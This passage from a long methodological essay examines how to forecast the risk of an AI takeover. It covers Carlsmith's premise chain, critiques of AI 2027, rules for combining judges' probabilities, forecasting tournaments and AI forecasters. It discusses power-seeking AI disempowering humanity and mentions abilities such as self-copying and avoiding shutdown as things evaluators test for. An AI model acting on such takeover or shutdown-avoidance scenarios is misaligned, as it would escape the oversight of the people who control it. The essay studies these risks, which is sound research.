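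Some answers also needed correction. One forecaster gave two sets of probabilities, based on two readings of "strategic awareness", the part of the APS definition about understanding power. Another entered 0.01% for several questions, although the written review implied answers such as "less than 0.5%" or none at all. Carlsmith could correct these in the published spreadsheet only because the forecasters had written out their reasoning.

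### Why Carlsmith moved so little

Carlsmith lowered his estimate slightly after the superforecasters' results. Few of their arguments changed his mind, and he wasn't sure how far to defer to numbers without persuasive reasons behind them, especially on long-range questions, where superforecasters' record is less proven. He also already knew that many thoughtful people gave lower figures than his, so the result did not surprise him much.

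He thought the sixth premise was largely a matter of ethics, and that a record of accurate forecasts doesn't qualify anyone to say whether a world run by AI systems would be a catastrophe. He therefore saw even less reason to defer to the median of 40%.

His other reasons are weaker. He conceded that higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more confident, so to be consistent, he should have become less confident when their numbers were lower. He also suspected that much of a good forecaster's skill lies in weighing considerations everyone already knows, which would hardly show in written reviews. If so, finding no new arguments in the reviews was weak evidence that the forecasters were wrong. He took some comfort from an earlier tournament in which experts and superforecasters still disagreed after debating the risk. One participant replied that there had been hardly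 any debate in their part of the tournament.

### AI 2027 and its critics

These answers are now several years old, and the ones about timing are the most out of date. Two of the more worried reviewers, Kokotajlo and Lifland, later published *AI 2027* with several co-authors in April 2025. It is a month-by-month story in which AI systems become better programmers than any human in early 2027 and far surpass people in most fields within a year. Five separate forecasts support the story, covering computing power, the date of the first superhuman coder, the speed of progress after that, the goals AI systems would develop, and the security of AI companies.

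The timelines forecast relied partly on "time horizons", a measure from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems. A system's time horizon is the length of the longest software task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task would take a skilled person. Time horizons had been doubling every few months. In one version of the forecast, each doubling took 10% less time than the last.

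In June 2025 the pseudonymous blogger titotal published a long critique of this model. A central objection was that the accelerating curve had little evidence behind it and practically determined the answer. Arithmetic supports the second point. Suppose the first doubling takes five months, and a superhuman coder must handle tasks that take a person a working year, or 2,000 hours.

| Horizon today | Doublings needed | Time if every doubling takes 5 months | Time if each takes 10% less |
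|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 11 | 55 months | 34 months |
| 1 minute | 17 | 85 months | 42 months |

If today's AI systems were 60 times worse, the result would come 30 months later with steady doubling, but only about seven months later on the accelerating curve. On that curve the horizon becomes infinite after 50 months, wherever it starts, so the measurements of current systems, the part of the forecast with the best data, hardly affect the date.

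The *AI 2027* team had asked outsiders to review drafts, and titotal noted that some had seen only parts. A commenter corrected this for the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, saying he had received everything, including the background forecasts, but had read only parts of it. Either way, a list of reviewers for a document this long doesn't show that any of them examined the curve. Organisers could easily fix that by asking each reviewer which sections they had checked.

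The team replaced its timelines and takeoff models in December 2025. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) describes the new version as one of a series of forecasts based on computing power. The roboticist Hans Moravec predicted human-level AI by 2010, then changed the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg, writing around 2000, predicted the late 2020s, and Cotra predicted about 2050. The new model keeps Cotra's idea of effective computing power but estimates how much AI systems need from METR's time horizons instead of from the brain. Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, co-wrote *AI 2027*, so his partial defence of Cotra's method also defends an approach that his own project built on.

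The new model still had the problem titotal found. A reader who tried it reported that the setting for how much easier or harder each doubling gets is still crucial.

The AI 2027 team could check its predictions because they were dated. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* estimated that measurable progress in 2025 ran at about 65% of the pace in the scenario, which is still much faster than Cotra's 2020 forecast implied.

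### Timelines in 2026

In early 2026 the estimates moved earlier again. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, now forecasts when the "Automated Coder" will arrive, an AI system so useful that a leading company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write code. Between December 2025 and the first update of 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved from late 2029 to mid-2028, and Lifland's moved by a similar amount. The reasons included results from newly tested models and a new version of METR's measurements. In its second update of 2026, the group reported slightly earlier dates and somewhat more confidence in them.

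Astral Codex Ten puts the range of current opinion on AGI at the late 2020s to the 2040s, with later dates coming mainly from people who expect today's methods to fail. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?* covers fast-growing AI revenue, METR's graph and early signs of AI helping to build AI, but it also discusses the trouble AI systems have running a business and gives four reasons why long timelines remain possible.

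Cotra, who now works at METR, has had to revise her forecasts faster than most. In January 2026 she made predictions about the year's progress in software engineering, and she wrote in her newsletter, Planned Obsolescence (2026), that they already seemed much too conservative a month or two later. Wallace gave the first premise 10% and Aschenbrenner gave it 25% when Cotra's median was still around 2050. Anyone using the twelve reviews today would need new estimates for that premise, but could still learn from what the reviewers wrote about the fifth and sixth.

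## Putting the separate judgments back together

Someone has to combine the premise probabilities into one number, and the method can change the answer a lot. Nine of Carlsmith's published reviewers gave a probability for all six premises: Aschenbrenner, Garfinkel, Kokotajlo, Levinstein, Lifland, Nanda, Tarsney, Thorstad and the anonymous engineer. The table combines their answers in four ways, weighting every reviewer equally.

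| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Take the median answer to each premise, then multiply | 9.6% |
| Average the answers to each premise, then multiply | 5.6% |
| Take the median of the nine overall probabilities | 3.5% |
| Average the nine overall probabilities | 13.6% |

### Averaging first or multiplying first

The premise medians are 65%, 80%, 65%, 63%, 50% and 90%. No reviewer gave that set of answers, and all but Kokotajlo and Lifland went below the median on at least one premise. Garfinkel gave the third premise 15%, the engineer gave the fourth 10%, and Aschenbrenner gave the first 25% and the fifth 20%. One low answer has little effect on a premise's median, but it lowers the overall probability of the reviewer who gave it. That is why the median of the overall probabilities is so much lower than 9.6%, the product of the premise medians.

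A smaller example shows how multiplying the medians can give a different result from taking the median of the judges' products. Suppose three judges each assess two premises. The first answers 10% and 90%, the second 90% and 10%, and the third 90% for both. The median for each premise is 90%, and the two medians multiply to 81%. The judges' own products are 9%, 9% and 81%, with a median of 9%. If every 10% and 90% is swapped, the medians multiply to 1%, but the median product is still 9%.

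The averages also differ because some reviewers leaned the same way throughout. Kokotajlo was above the median on every premise, and Garfinkel was never above it. Multiplying each reviewer's six answers and averaging the nine products gives 11.2%, twice the 5.6% from averaging the answers to each premise and then multiplying. The two figures would be close if reviewers who gave high answers on one premise did not tend to give high answers on the others. The rest of the gap to 13.6% comes almost entirely from Kokotajlo, whose stated total was higher than the product of his six answers.

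In a divided review nobody judges the whole chain, so the organisers can use only the first two methods. They cannot tell whether the specialists who doubted one premise would also have doubted the others.

### When a stated total differs from the product

Kokotajlo's probabilities for the six premises multiply to about 44%, but he gave 65% overall. In the discussion of *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, he says that his real view is more pessimistic than the product for reasons connected with the multiple-stage fallacy. Small increases in his premise probabilities would close the gap. Their product is the same as if he had given every premise 87%, and giving every premise 93% would produce 65%.

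Garfinkel had the opposite experience. His published 0.4% is simply the product of his answers, and he was a little surprised by how small it was. He would have predicted closer to a couple of per cent. He thought the number of steps might have biased the result downwards, even if the argument needs all of them.

Eight of the nine totals are within a percentage point of the product of the reviewer's premise probabilities, so most reviewers probably calculated their totals by multiplying. The median of 3.5% therefore mostly summarizes those products, and is weak evidence of what the reviewers would have answered if asked directly.

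The superforecasters' medians multiply to about 0.2%, but their median for the whole argument was 1%. For the product to reach 1% with the other five medians unchanged, the median for the fifth premise would have to be about 24% instead of 5%. Most forecasters gave low answers to the later premises, but if the exceptions came from different people on different premises, many individual products could be higher than the product of the medians, as in the three-judge example. Forecasters may also have judged the total directly and stopped at 1% because smaller numbers felt too precise. The medians alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

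A judge's total can be higher than the product without contradiction, because the product is only a lower bound on the risk, but a total below the product is inconsistent. Whenever the two differ, the organisers can ask the judge to change a premise, change the total or name the missing route.

### Dependence between events

Suppose there is a 40% chance that safe AI systems are much harder to build than dangerous ones. If they are, a serious failure has a 70% chance of growing beyond anyone's control, perhaps because nobody knows how to repair the system responsible. If they aren't, the chance is 20%.

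A security specialist who hears only "How likely is a serious failure to grow beyond control?" should average over both cases:

0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 40%

The second specialist's 40% is a correct answer to the question. But multiplying it by the 40% for the first premise gives 16%, which treats the two events as unrelated. The probability of both is 0.4 × 0.7, or 28%, where 0.7 is the probability of the second premise if the first is true. Neither specialist made a mistake about their own subject, but the organisers should have asked the second one for that probability.

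Dependence between premises can also lower the combined probability. If Wallace is right that nobody can build APS systems without understanding their goals, then Carlsmith's first premise, if true, is evidence against his third, and a specialist who ignored the connection would give the third too high a probability.

### Dependence between judges

Judges' errors can be correlated across premises even when the premises are independent. Suppose an optimist gives each of two premises 10%, a pessimist gives each 90%, and the organisers trust them equally. Multiplying each judge's probabilities gives 1% for the optimist and 81% for the pessimist, which average to 41%. If the organisers instead average the judges on each premise first, they get 50% for each premise and a product of 25%. With six premises, the first method gives 27% and the second gives 1.6%.

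Whether 41% or 25% is right depends on why the judges disagree. Suppose one of them understands AI and the other does not. If the first premise came true, that would be strong evidence for the pessimist, whose weight should rise from 50% to 90%. The second premise would then have a probability of 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1, or 82%, and both premises together would have a probability of 50% × 82%, or 41%. Averaging premise by premise leaves out this change in weight. But if the judges are equally likely to have the better view on each premise, independently of the other premise, 25% is right.

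Field found two groups among AI experts, one that sees AI as a tool and one that sees it as an agent, and they look more like the first case. To allow for this, a divided review could ask every panellist which view they hold, calculate the whole chain separately for each group, and then average the totals. The separate totals would also show readers how much the forecast depends on that disagreement.

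Judgments that agree can also be hard to combine, because the right answer depends on whether the judges used the same evidence. Suppose two specialists both start at 50%, and each reads a study that moves them to 20%. If they read the same study, their combined answer should be 20%. If they read two unrelated studies of equal strength, each study cuts the odds from 1 to 1 down to 1 to 4, and both together cut them to 1 to 16, or about 6%. Averaging gives 20% in both cases. The organisers need the judges' reasons to tell which case applies.

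### What to tell a specialist about the earlier premises

Open Philanthropy asked Carlsmith's reviewers for rough probabilities on claims that it admitted were loosely defined, and invited them to email or call Carlsmith with questions while they read. This was workable because each reviewer had the whole report. A specialist who sees only one premise needs more help with the assumptions behind it.

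The instructions should give the earlier premises in the exact words that the other panels judged, along with the definitions. They should tell the specialist to treat those premises as facts they have just learned. A useful question to include is "If all this had happened, which of your present beliefs would probably have been wrong?" For example, someone who expects companies to catch dangerous systems in testing should notice that, by the time they judge Carlsmith's fifth premise, testing has already failed badly.

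How the earlier premises came true also matters. Carlsmith's first premise, that APS systems become possible by 2070, would be true whether they became possible in 2030 or 2069. In *Comments on Carlsmith's “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”*, Soares says he would give humanity much better odds if advanced AI arrived after 2070, so the difference between 2030 and 2069 could matter too.

Suppose that if APS systems arrive in time, there is a 40% chance that they come early and a 60% chance that they come late. The panel on the third premise gives 60% for an early arrival and 30% for a late one. The panel on disempowerment gives 60% and 20%. If each panel averages over the dates by itself, they report 42% and 36%, which multiply to 15%. Following each date through both premises gives:

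0.4 × 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.3 × 0.2 = 18%

The second panel mistakenly used the original odds of early and late arrival. Early arrival makes the third premise more likely, so if that premise is true, early arrival is also more likely. Asking both panels for separate answers for early and late arrival solves the problem and adds only one question per specialist.

It is hard to decide who should judge a link between premises from different fields. Whether failures are harder to contain when alignment is hard, for example, is a question about both machine learning and security. Somebody who has worked in both fields would be the natural judge, but few people have. Otherwise, two specialists, one from each panel, could discuss a written scenario and then answer separately. In the example above, if one put the chance of losing control at 70% and the other at 50%, the total would be 28% or 20%. If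 that difference matters for the decision, the link deserves more attention than either premise. The generalist in NRC's guidance could look for links that neither panel has noticed, though no experiments have tested this arrangement.

### Carrying ranges through a chain

When specialists give ranges instead of single figures, the organisers have to multiply distributions. They usually do this with Monte Carlo simulation, a method based on repeated random draws, as NUREG-1150 and SaferAI did.

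In *Dissolving the Fermi Paradox*, Sandberg, Drexler and Ord (2018) used it on the Drake equation, a well-known chain of guesses. The physicist Enrico Fermi asked in 1950 why nobody had seen signs of other civilisations in a galaxy with so many stars. The Drake equation estimates how many civilisations there should be by multiplying seven factors, from the rate at which stars form to how long a civilisation stays detectable. Most people who use it enter one number for each factor.

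Their simplified example has nine factors, each equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 0.2. Using the midpoint, 0.1, for each gives a one-in-a-billion chance of a civilisation at any given star. A galaxy of 100 billion stars should then have about 100 civilisations, and the chance that it has none is 3.7 × 10⁻⁴⁴. When the researchers drew the factors at random instead, the galaxy was empty in 21.45% of runs, because a few low draws are enough to leave it empty. The average number of civilisations is still 100, but galaxies with very many civilisations account for much of that average, and the median is only about nine.

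The researchers then used real estimates, drawing each factor at random from its published values and multiplying the results. Published totals range from 0.0003 to 100 million civilisations in the galaxy, and 64% of these totals are above 100. The runs gave an average of 53 million, but 30% of them gave less than one. When the researchers used their own ranges for what scientists know about each factor, the average was 27 million and the median was 0.32. An empty galaxy would then not be very surprising, because 52% of those runs gave less than one civilisation.

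Most of this comes from one factor, how often life begins on a suitable planet, for which the researchers used a spread of 50 orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in either direction. Even with every other factor at its most optimistic published value, 41% of the runs gave less than one civilisation. Anyone who finds that spread too wide can fairly object that much of the result comes from the researchers' own judgment. They also treated the factors as uncorrelated. Olle Häggström and Vilhelm Verendel had shown that strong enough correlations can change related arguments, but Sandberg and colleagues found only modest effects in the two cases they checked.

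New evidence about the conclusion also mainly changes the estimate for the least certain factor. When researchers took into account that nobody has detected a civilisation, their median for the origin of life fell by a factor of between seven and 10³⁷, depending on how they modelled the search. Their median for how long civilisations last fell by a factor of about two at most. In a chain of AI premises, surprising evidence about the outcome should likewise change the estimate for the least certain premise most.

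### The same approach applied to AI risk

*‘Dissolving’ AI Risk*, Bates's entry in a 2022 essay contest run by the FTX Future Fund, applied the method to Carlsmith's argument. Forty-two volunteers from three online communities interested in AI risk, 14 of whom described themselves as at least marginally expert, answered six questions adapted from Carlsmith's premises. The questions left out whether anyone would invent such systems. Combining the answers to each question and then multiplying the results gave an 18.7% chance of catastrophe.

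Bates then created 5,000 artificial forecasts, each using a randomly chosen respondent's answer to every question. Just over half of them put the risk below 3%, while about 5% put it at 50% or more. The headline figure was 1.6%.

That figure is a geometric mean of odds. Odds are the probability of an event divided by the probability that it does not happen, so a 20% chance has odds of 0.25. The geometric mean of *n* numbers is the *n*th root of their product. The ordinary average of the same 5,000 forecasts was 9.65%.

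Several readers of the essay raised a strong objection to its choice of average. Suppose two engineers inspect a dam. One gives it a 10% chance of failing tonight and the other gives 0.001%, and each is equally likely to be right. The chance of failure is about 5%, and people downstream should act on that. The geometric mean of odds gives 0.1%. That method has done well in tests on forecasting questions with known answers, where forecasters have mostly seen the same evidence and weighed one another's views. It does badly when one judge is right and the other has misunderstood the problem.

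The Fermi analysis does not support the geometric mean either. Sandberg and colleagues calculated the probability of an empty galaxy by averaging over all their runs. The equivalent for AI is the average probability of catastrophe, 9.65%. Finding this average doesn't require simulation, because when the draws are independent, the average of the products equals the product of the averages. Bates later calculated that product as 9.74%. The small difference comes from chance and missing answers.

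Bates slightly preferred the geometric mean, but cared more about the spread. If the risk is either very low or very high, a plan for a middling risk may suit neither case, so which it is is worth investigating. Carlsmith's fifth premise, that AI systems seeking power would go on to disempower humanity, best separated low-risk forecasts from high-risk ones. It also accounted for almost all of the difference between the self-described experts, who put the chance at about three in four, and everyone else, who put it at about one in two.

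The simulation also broke the links between each person's answers. In reply to a reader, Bates multiplied every respondent's own answers for comparison.

| How the answers were combined | Average | Geometric mean of odds |
|---|---|---|
| Each respondent's own answers | 17.3% | 2.3% |
| Answers drawn at random from different respondents | 9.65% | 1.6% |

Mixing the answers nearly halved the average, much as averaging premise by premise did with Carlsmith's reviewers. Bates's count of low answers helps explain the drop. Only ten of the 42 people gave any answer below 10%, but those ten gave 19 such answers. If those answers were scattered at random, at least 38% of the artificial forecasts would contain one or more, compared with 24% of the real ones.

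The survey had other weaknesses, some of which Bates acknowledged. Respondents understood "alignment" differently, and only some assumed that no other catastrophe would happen first. The spread between 42 people's best guesses is also not the same as the uncertainty a specialist would report about a premise. An organiser with real ranges from specialists could avoid the scrambling by first drawing a shared assumption in each run, such as an early arrival date or AI as an agent, and then drawing every premise from answers that share it.

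### One extreme answer

A premise at 100% leaves the product unchanged, and a premise near zero can reduce it to almost nothing. One commenter on *Reviews of “Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?”* therefore suggested that judges should be more hesitant to assign very low probabilities than very high ones. Giving a premise 100% should be no more controversial than leaving it off the list. Adding ten trivial premises and giving each 99% instead of 100% would cut the product by about a tenth.

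Extreme answers can also dominate when organisers combine people's totals. Thorstad's overall probability was 0.00002%, or one in five million, and Kokotajlo's was 65%. The table shows the combined results with each of these totals left out in turn.

| Nine overall probabilities | All nine | Without Thorstad | Without Kokotajlo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 13.6% | 15.3% | 7.2% |
| Median | 3.5% | 6.3% | 2.8% |
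| Geometric mean of odds | 1.4% | 5.6% | 0.8% |

Kokotajlo's answer accounts for more than half of the average. Thorstad's has little effect on it, because answers can't go below zero, which limits how much a low one can reduce the average. His answer affects the geometric mean the most. If he had said 0.02%, which is still only one in 5,000, the geometric mean would have been 3.1% instead of 1.4%, and the average would have stayed at 13.6%.

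Dropping extreme answers can shift the combined estimate even when the same share is cut from each end. When Bates removed the highest and lowest tenth of the answers to each question, the geometric mean rose from 1.6% to about 7%, because the low answers had pulled it down more than the high answers had pulled it up.

The method of combining answers matters more in a divided review, because each premise has fewer judges. If the only two specialists on the third premise had been Thorstad, at 0.1%, and the engineer, at 80%, their average would be 40% and their geometric mean of odds 6%. The forecast for the whole argument would differ almost sevenfold depending on which the organisers used. The organisers should choose the rule before they see any answers, and ask for the reasoning behind any extreme answer before they apply it. Other specialists could then examine an objection like Thorstad's,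 and a short conversation could clear up a misreading like the one the anonymous academic may have made on the sixth premise.

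## Specialists, generalist forecasters and AI models as judges

A divided review assumes that people who know a premise's subject will judge it better than anyone else. That assumption is safe for questions about how a reactor valve works, but less safe for predictions about 2060. Organisers can also ask people with a record of accurate forecasts on many subjects, or use AI models.

### Experts and skilled forecasters

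The psychologist Philip Tetlock ran the best-known test of expert forecasting, described in *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). Over about twenty years, he collected more than 80,000 forecasts from 284 people who commented or advised on politics and economics for a living. A typical question had three possible answers, such as a country's growth rising, falling or staying about the same. On average, the experts did about as well as random guessing and worse than simple rules, such as assuming that a trend would continue. They were no more accurate on their own subjects than on others. Those who explained everything through one big idea did worst, especially on long-range forecasts in their own field. Some knowledge did help, since students who had read only a short briefing did worse than the experts.

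Tetlock later co-led the Good Judgment Project, which identified the first superforecasters in a tournament that IARPA ran from 2011 to 2015. The often-repeated claim that these forecasters beat intelligence analysts with access to secret information by about 30% comes from a newspaper column by David Ignatius, who relied on a leak. Much of the data is still classified. Some of the difference may come from the method, because the analysts traded on an internal prediction market while the project used an algorithm to combine its forecasters' answers. Analysts could also bet on questions outside their specialism, so the result doesn't show that superforecasters beat specialists on the specialists' own subjects.

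Knowledge may count for more in technical fields. In April 2020, Recchia, Freeman and Spiegelhalter asked 140 British experts, such as epidemiologists and statisticians, and 2,086 members of the public to make four forecasts about the COVID-19 pandemic. The experts were more accurate, even compared with the most numerate quarter of the public. But they were overconfident. For each forecast, they gave a range they thought had a 75% chance of containing the true figure, and on average only 1.8 of the four ranges did. The study did not compare them with superforecasters.

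Most of these questions had answers within a few years. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) argue in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to existential risk, because forecasters learn too slowly whether they were right and good short-term substitutes for the long-term questions are hard to find.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

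The Forecasting Research Institute tried to adapt the tournament to such risks. From June to October 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts answered questions about AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other threats. The institute's *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* describes four stages. Participants worked alone, then in teams of only superforecasters or only experts, then in mixed teams, and finally read another team's arguments. The institute paid bonuses to people who gave persuasive reasons and accurately predicted what others would forecast.

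The table gives the median forecasts for 2100. A catastrophe here means that more than 10% of the world's population dies within five years. The experts in the last row are those who specialised in AI.

| Event by 2100 | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe from any cause | 20% | 9% |
| Human extinction from any cause | 6% | 1% |
| Human extinction caused by AI | 3% | 0.38% |

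The two groups disagreed most about AI and least about nuclear war. Neither group changed its views much after four months of discussion. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants looked for evidence for what they already believed, since nobody would prove them wrong for decades. The people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts about the distant future but not about the next few years. They also overestimated how worried the others were.

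The tournament's format may also explain the lack of movement. In the forum discussion of the institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, one commenter pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters. A participant recalled often waiting more than a week for feedback and forgetting the details by the time it came.

The same discussion raised the problem that the answer format can affect estimates of very low probabilities. In a related survey of the public, people who answered in odds, such as "1 in 10,000", put the risk of extinction about a million times lower than people who answered in percentages. An employee of the institute expected a smaller effect on experts and superforecasters, but nobody had measured it. Organisers who expect answers below 1% could ask some judges for odds and others for percentages, to see how much the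 format matters.

### How the two groups did

By 2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to the AI outcomes that occurred. The first three rows cover standard tests of AI models in mathematics, general knowledge and reading long texts.

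| Outcome | Domain experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups underestimated AI, the superforecasters by more. But the experts were further off on green technology, where they expected faster progress than the superforecasters did. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. The experts also expected machines to capture 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air that year, and the superforecasters expected 0.32 million. The true figure was 0.01 million. The experts may have done better on AI partly because they expected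 rapid progress from technology in general, and AI did progress rapidly.

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The gap between the best and worst groups of participants was 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Members of the public did far worse. But individual forecasters in the tournament did no better than either of two simple rules, predicting no change or predicting that the current trend would continue.

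Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy by about one standard deviation, more than five times the gap between specialists and generalists. The number of judges on a premise may therefore matter more than which group they come from. That would be a problem for a review that divides up the premises so that only two people judge each one.

The tournament also tested whether accuracy on short-term questions could show whom to trust about long-term risk. The correlations between short-term accuracy and estimates of long-term risk were all close to zero. Weighting judges by their short-term scores, as the classical model does with seed questions, would therefore have favoured neither the worried nor the unworried judges.

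### The adversarial collaboration

In April and May 2023, the Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk and gave them eight weeks to find out why. Eleven were sceptics, nine of them superforecasters. The other eleven were worried experts, whom the organisers found through staff at Open Philanthropy, which funded the project, and through the wider effective altruism community, where concern about AI risk is common. The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical worried participant 31. The institute published the results in 2024.

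The sceptics' median probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's fell from 25% to 20%, though many participants did not attribute their changes to the arguments. Each group could summarise the other's case well, so misunderstanding explains little of the gap between them.

They agreed that AI would outperform people at most economically relevant thinking by 2100 (90% among the sceptics and 88% among the worried). They disagreed about what would follow:

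- how long AI would take to go far beyond human ability in every relevant field
- how often AI systems would develop goals that could lead to human extinction
- whether killing every human would be hard even for a very advanced AI
- how well society would respond to the danger.

The worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. Similarly, the superforecasters who judged Carlsmith's premises gave higher probabilities than he did that powerful systems would exist, but much lower probabilities that those systems would defeat humanity.

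The groups also looked for questions that could be answered by 2030 and would bring their views closer together. One of the best was whether METR or a similar organisation would find that AI systems had dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves and avoiding shutdown. The researchers expected the answer to close only about 5% of the gap, or 1.2 of the 22.7 percentage points between a typical pair.

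Part of the reason is arithmetic. Suppose a worried person puts the risk at 20%, a sceptic puts it at 1%, and both give some event a 50% chance. If the event happens, they will move to 30% and 2%. If it doesn't, they will move to 10% and 0%. The gap will be either 28 or 10 points, which averages to 19, the same as today. An event can be expected to narrow the gap only if the two people disagree about how likely it is. In the earlier tournament, the people most and least worried about AI had agreed closely on 45 short-term questions, so near-term events could be expected to narrow the gap between them only a little.

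The worried participants were also more willing to rely on theoretical arguments with several steps, while the sceptics doubted that such arguments help to forecast the future and gave more weight to the fact that the world usually changes slowly. In the forum discussion, one reader thought this difference followed from the positions themselves, since anyone who predicts a break with the past has to explain why it will happen, while a sceptic can point to the record. Another replied that long arguments about the future are still usually wrong. This matters for splitting forecasts into premises, because a sceptic of this kind could give a probability for every premise and still not believe the product of the probabilities.

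### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The institute now repeatedly surveys AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. Its *Introducing LEAP* describes the panel as a three-year project. The experts' and superforecasters' forecasts of AI progress have become similar.

The Forecasting Research Institute reported that in 2022 superforecasters gave a 20.5% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would say by 2050 that artificial general intelligence existed, while the AI experts, of whom there were only five, gave 46%. The panel's survey of April and May 2026 asked whether most panellists would agree by 2100 that such a system existed. According to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), both groups gave this an 80% chance. If it happened, the superforecasters' median date was 2047 and the experts' was 2050, which implies that each group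 gave roughly a 40% chance by its median date. The definitions differ, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that the superforecasters changed their forecasts more than the experts did.

Answers to repeated questions support this. In mid-2025, panellists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on a ten-point scale. When 264 experts and superforecasters answered again nine months later, the experts' average had risen by 0.20 points and the superforecasters' by 0.39. The median forecasts in both groups were that by the end of 2026, AI systems would be able to complete software tasks of about three and a half hours 80% of the time. Before the survey closed, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for one new model.

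The next survey, in May and June 2026, was about harm. The institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports the median expert's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe, defined as in the tournament, under two assumptions about AI progress up to 2030. In the slow case, AI is a capable assistant, while in the rapid case it can match or surpass the best people at mental and physical tasks.

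| AI-caused catastrophe by | Slow progress | Rapid progress |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

A divided review needs conditional probabilities like these. One panel could judge how fast AI will progress, and another could judge what would follow at each speed. If rapid progress had a 30% chance and slow progress were the only alternative, the risk by 2100 would be 0.3 × 10% + 0.7 × 2%, or 4.4%.

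Both groups thought that by 2050 AI would probably cause at least one event that killed 50 people or did $100 billion of damage. The superforecasters put the chance at 70%, the experts at 62% and the public at 35%. A single plane crash could meet this threshold, which is far below the $1 trillion in Carlsmith's fourth premise, so the two groups' agreement on it is weak evidence about the later premises.

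The panel has also had trouble with wording. One early question asked what share of panellists would later say that AI progress had been rapid, and the institute first reported the answers as the probability of rapid progress, which is a different quantity. Someone who gives rapid progress a 20% chance might expect 90% of the panel to say it happened if it did, and 10% to say so if it did not. That person would forecast a share of 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%, or 26%. The institute corrected its report after titotal, the critic of *AI 2027*, explained the mistake.

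### Who becomes a specialist

Some specialists in AI risk became worried by studying it, but others entered the field because they were already worried, and people who looked into the risk and dismissed it mostly work on something else. In the Persuasion Tournament, about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for nuclear war and disease, which suggests that their answers reflect a general outlook as well as knowledge of AI.

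Adding more specialists from the same source will not correct this selection. It would help to include people who know the subject but did not choose it because of the danger, such as engineers who train AI models but do not work on safety. Organisers could also ask all panellists what they thought about the risk before they entered the field, then compare the answers of those who changed their minds with the answers of those who did not.

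Outsiders lack specialist knowledge. Participants at the workshop that Jackson and colleagues reported thought that useful estimates of AI misuse require deep knowledge of a field and a good understanding of AI development, and that very few people have both. They were also unsure whether superforecasters could judge narrow technical questions, such as how much a given ability would help at one step of a cyberattack. A briefing can supply some of the missing knowledge, but its writer can also steer the answers.

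Some premises, such as Carlsmith's fifth, have no specialists. Nobody has studied how a society recovers from a trillion dollars of damage by power-seeking AI systems, and the question involves computer security, politics, military history and machine learning. A mixed panel that includes some skilled forecasters is probably the best available choice. Carlsmith's sixth premise is partly a moral question, so specialists can forecast only what AI systems would do with the power. Averaging people's values hides their disagreement about the moral part, so it would be clearer to report the forecast under each of the main moral views.

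### AI models as forecasters

AI models are cheap enough to answer every question many times. The main public comparison with superforecasters is ForecastBench, a test that the Forecasting Research Institute keeps adding new questions to. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, November 2025) reports that a system built at the investment firm Bridgewater did as well as superforecasters on ForecastBench. In this system, several AI agents research a question separately, and another agent looks for disagreements between them and does more research to resolve those. On 1,610 questions from busy prediction markets, the system did slightly worse than the market price, but combining the two beat the price alone.

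The main dispute is whether the comparison between superforecasters and AI models is fair. Warren Hatch, who heads Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, objects in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that the superforecasters' answers are two years old and that newer AI models answer different questions. ForecastBench adjusts for how hard the questions are, which adds uncertainty. A system tested on the old questions may find news published after the event. Alur and colleagues built a tool to detect this. A reader of the institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* complained that the benchmark is biased against the models, because it compares one model with the median of a whole crowd.

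Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) reports that superforecasters on the institute's panel expected AI to beat their score by 2028, two years earlier than the experts expected. Several added that this would prove little, because many of the questions are about weather, sport and financial data. There is far less data on the remaining premises of an argument like Carlsmith's.

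Alur and colleagues also found that models hedge. A model might give 60% when 85% would be right, or 95% when the answer is certain. In a long chain of premises, hedging lowers the product of the probabilities, as happens when reviewers avoid extreme figures. One correction, in its simplest form, raises the odds to a fixed power. With a power of 1.7, odds of 4 to 1 (80%) become about 10.6 to 1 (91%). But organisers have to choose the power by testing it on questions with known answers, and models may hedge differently on questions about future AI.

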